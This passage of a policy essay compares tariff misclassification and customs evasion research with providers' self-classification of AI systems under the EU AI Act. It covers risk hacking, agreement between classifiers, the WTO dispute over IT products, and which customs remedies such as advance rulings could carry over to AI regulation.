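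Bibler, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance*, studied the tariffs that six economies imposed on American goods in the 2018 trade war. They inferred compliance from how far trade fell. If purchases fell less than they normally would under a tariff of that size, buyers were probably not paying all of it. By this measure, compliance fell from about 78 per cent to 53 per cent after the tariffs rose. The shortfall includes legal avoidance, such as refunds on parts that a firm later re-exports, so it is not all fraud. Compliance was nearly complete for standardised goods, which have reference prices that officials can check, and much lower for goods that vary from one maker to another.

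Totals taken from trade gaps need similar care. The Miami Herald reported a record gap of $112 billion between what China said it had exported to the United States in a year and what American customs said had arrived. That figure doesn't separate false codes from false values or other causes, such as China's tax rebates.

Closing one route for cheating can also move it to another. Javorcik and Narciso, in *WTO Accession and Tariff Evasion*, studied 15 countries that joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) between 1996 and 2008. On joining, a country normally has to accept the price on the exporter's invoice, so corrupt officials can no longer agree a false price with an importer. Before accession, a tariff ten percentage points higher went with a 6.5 per cent larger gap in declared prices. That link disappeared after accession, but importers began to under-report quantities more, and there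 were signs of more false labelling too, so total evasion stayed the same. In Ecuador, which had obtained a five-year delay in adopting the pricing rule, the link lasted until the delay ended.

### Would AI providers do the same?

AI providers have a similar motive. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses its methods or adjusts what it measures to get its system placed in a lower risk class. Providers may themselves judge that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, and the EU has published no method for calculating risk.

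The Act's definition of risk leaves plenty of room for this, because the probability of harm depends on which event the provider counts. Suppose the office assistant wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand. The provider can correctly report a probability of 0.1 per cent per applicant. But a supermarket chain with 20,000 applicants a year should expect about 20 wrongful rejections, and the probability of at least one is almost 100 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies starting with severity, which would make it harder to hide a serious harm behind a small probability.

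Their warning is an argument about incentives, and nobody can yet measure an evasion gap for AI. Customs researchers had two records of the same shipment, made by people with different interests. A regulator could get a similar pair of records by asking a sample of business customers what they use an assistant for and comparing their answers with the seller's stated purpose. The existing evidence is only suggestive. DLA Piper has observed that many providers advertise uses in recruitment and other sensitive fields, and OpenAI reports fast-growing use of its coding agent among recruiting staff. Neither compared these uses with what the providers' terms forbid.

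New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide whether the law applies to their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others had broken it and which had no tool that it covered. A provider that classifies its own product under the AI Act creates the same difficulty, unless it has to show an authority its reasons.

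The trade studies also suggest that if the Commission stops providers from relying on a bare exclusion in their terms, some may instead claim that their tool does only preparatory work, or split a ranking tool into several harmless-looking ones. A regulator that checked only the terms would miss this, just as a customs office that checked only prices would miss false quantities. General-purpose assistants also resemble goods that vary between makers more than standardised goods, because inspectors have no reference product to help them judge whether a description is honest.

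The furniture example suggests a more basic remedy, reducing the reward for a false label. At present, a recruitment tool just outside the high-risk class escapes nearly all the duties of one just inside it. Having more classes, with smaller differences in duties between them, would weaken the motive to cheat at each boundary, but it would also create more boundaries for honest people to disagree about.

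### A dispute over screens, set-top boxes and printers

Governments can disagree about how to classify a product even when everyone knows what it does. In the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the EU and other WTO members promised to abolish duties on a range of computer and communications products. By 2008 the EU was charging up to 14 per cent on certain flat screens, 13.9 per cent on some set-top boxes and 6 per cent on some multifunction printers. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained to the WTO.

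The EU argued that these products had acquired functions that took them outside the duty-free categories. A screen with a digital socket could show films from a video player as well as pictures from a computer. Some of the set-top boxes could record programmes, and the printers could copy. The complainants replied that these were still the products the EU had promised to admit without duty.

A WTO panel found against the EU on all three products in August 2010. An extra capability did not automatically remove a screen or a set-top box from its category. The panel also held that a machine that scans a page and prints the scan is not photocopying in the sense of the tariff heading the EU had used. The EU did not appeal. (The Court of Justice reached a similar result for the Sky+ box the following year, in a case about the EU's own tariff.)

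This dispute could have arisen even if both sides had described the machines honestly. The governments disagreed about how far a new function changes what a product is, and that question comes up whenever a seller adds a feature to an AI assistant. The Ford case is a smaller example. Two courts classified the van under different headings even though the parties did not dispute the important facts about it.

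The negotiators of 1996 expected some disagreement, so they promised duty-free treatment for one list of products, including flat screens and set-top boxes, however each country classified them. AI legislators could do the same by attaching a legal obligation to a described function, such as ranking job applicants, regardless of how the whole product is classified. Two authorities could then disagree about the assistant's class without leaving the applicants unprotected.

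### How often do classifiers disagree?

Grainger cites an estimate by Canada's auditor general that importers misclassified 20 per cent of goods brought into the country in 2015–16. That figure doesn't distinguish fraud from error. The customs officials and managers Grainger interviewed thought that honest mistakes were about as likely to raise the duty as to lower it, though Grainger adds that someone should test this.

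*Containing Tariff Evasion* (Anne, Chalendard and colleagues, 2023) used shipping container identification numbers to match French export declarations with Madagascar's import declarations for the same containers. The two sides recorded the same set of products for only half the containers. Most of the misclassifications made no difference to the tariff rate, and in more than two-fifths of containers the importer had reported values in a way that increased its own bill. Someone who treated every mismatch as cheating would therefore accuse many firms that had only made costly mistakes.

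Deliberate evasion still mattered a great deal. Tariff revenue would have been 24 per cent higher if importers had declared everything as the French exporters did. Misclassification accounted for about a third of the losses. Five importers caused three-quarters of all the losses, and a firm's identity predicted discrepancies better than the kind of product did. Inspectors' corrections to declared values recovered only 1.8 per cent of the lost revenue.

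An AI authority could use the same distinction. If providers classify their own systems too strictly about as often as too leniently, the rules are probably unclear and better guidance should help. If nearly all the errors favour the provider, the authority should suspect self-interest and first check the providers with the most such errors.

The best-known figures for AI come from March 2023, when the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in business under the draft Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and found 40 per cent unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety. The final Act added exceptions for minor tasks, and the Commission has since drafted many examples, so the unclear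 share may be quite different today.

The study didn't measure how often two people reach the same answer, but its figures can illustrate why agreement matters. Suppose two officials classify 100 such systems. They agree on the 18 clear high-risk cases and the 42 clear low-risk ones, and each tosses a coin for the other 40. On average, they will agree about 80 systems, but of the 48 that at least one of them calls high-risk, both will do so for only 28. The providers of the other 20 would have good reason to prefer the official who called their system low-risk.

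Some of the 80 per cent agreement could be due to chance. Each official calls 38 of the 100 systems high-risk, so they would agree on about 53 even if they classified everything at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example it is 0.58.

Few published tests have measured how consistently people apply the final Act. A good test would give several national authorities the same product files, including the terms, manual and advertisements, and have them classify each product independently. Researchers could test language models in the same way, but a model that answers consistently may still be wrong. Grainger found that software for suggesting tariff codes had varying success, and lists "the software told us" among importers' risky shortcuts, along with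 copying the code from a supplier's invoice. An employer that copies the risk class from a seller's website takes much the same risk, because the seller may have had a different use in mind.

### Asking the questions in the right order

Some disagreements arise because people misunderstand the Act's structure. The Commission draws the Act's four risk levels as a pyramid, with "limited" risk between high and minimal. Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that this picture distorts the law. The "limited" level consists of transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. These duties apply alongside the risk classes, so they are not a separate class. The pyramid also leaves out systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk, although the Act has separate rules for them.

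The pyramid can mislead officials into thinking that the office assistant belongs in only one level. One official may classify it as limited-risk because it has a chat window, while another may classify it as high-risk because an employer uses it to rank applicants. On Gasiola's account, they needn't choose, because a high-risk assistant can also have transparency duties.

Gasiola would replace the pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a chart in which each yes-or-no answer leads either to another question or to a final class. The classifier first asks whether the product is an AI system and, only if it is, moves on to the risk levels. Exceptions need care because a system exempt from a ban may still be subject to duties. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a system covered by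 this exception moves down only one level and remains high-risk.

Asking the questions in a fixed order helps two officials find where they disagree, but it can't make them agree. If they have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of four questions, they will agree on all four only about 66 per cent of the time, assuming the answers are independent. They would agree on the class somewhat more often, because different answers sometimes lead to the same class. The hardest questions about an assistant, such as whether it "materially" influences a decision, require judgment wherever they come in the chart.

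### Which customs remedies could AI law use?

Customs law has several ways to settle disagreements, and *Post* (1991) shows how they work together. The European Court of Justice held that a powder made from whey, with 76.6 per cent protein, was not whey for tariff purposes because it contained only about a fourteenth of the usual lactose. An international committee had chosen the same classification, but had added that the tariff should change in future so that both products came under one subheading. The Court disregarded that proposal and the differing practice in some member states because neither changed the wording then in force.

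The AI Act has counterparts for most of these remedies, though some are weaker.

| Customs remedy | What it does | Nearest counterpart in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | Binds customs to a code for one product | Advice from an authority or the Commission's service desk |
| Explanatory notes | Clarify the headings without binding the courts | Commission guidelines, which don't bind the courts either |
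| Committee opinions | Encourage the same answer in every country | The European AI Board, where member states' representatives advise on consistent application |
| Classification regulations | Settle the code for a described product across the EU | No direct equivalent |
| Court judgments | Settle the meaning of disputed wording | The same courts, once cases reach them |
| Revised headings | Adapt the categories to new products | The Commission's power to amend the list of high-risk uses |

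The Court of Justice of the European Union describes its role in tariff cases as limited. It explains the rules and can strike down a classification regulation, but it leaves national authorities and courts to classify the actual goods. AI cases would probably work the same way, so a judgment about one office assistant might not settle the next case.

Revising the categories can also take time. The World Customs Organization normally updates the Harmonized System every five years, but the next edition is due in 2028, six years after the last. The Commission can add a use to the AI Act's list without waiting for a fixed date, but it must first show that the use is at least as risky as those already listed, and it has no official method for calculating risk.

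The most important gap is the lack of binding advance rulings. Korea's confirmation procedure comes closer. In the EU, a provider can ask for advice, but an authority may still disagree later. Binding rulings would help honest providers most, since dishonest ones could choose not to ask. Customs authorities publish many of their rulings in searchable databases, so importers can see how officials treated similar goods. Publishing AI rulings would give providers similar examples, although they would want to keep some technical details secret.

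Because software changes after its release, the authority could tie an AI ruling to a dated set of documents, functions and restrictions. The ruling would still apply if the seller switched to a faster model but left these unchanged. It would end if the seller added a tool for scoring CVs or advertised the product to recruiters. The seller would know in advance which changes required a new application.

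Rulings and guidance do little to stop a provider that intends to mislead, so authorities also need to inspect products and punish false classifications. Article 80 of the AI Act lets a market surveillance authority examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, the provider faces a fine.

Such disputes can last more than a decade. American customs notified Ford of its investigation in February 2012, the appeal court ruled in 2019, and the settlement came in 2024. The seller of an office assistant could replace its model several times in a tenth of that period. Customs charged the 25 per cent rate on the disputed shipment and left Ford to sue for a refund. Job applicants have no such remedy, so an AI authority would need a provisional rule while a dispute continued. The authority could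 require safeguards for the ranking function immediately and let the seller keep supplying the assistant for letters.
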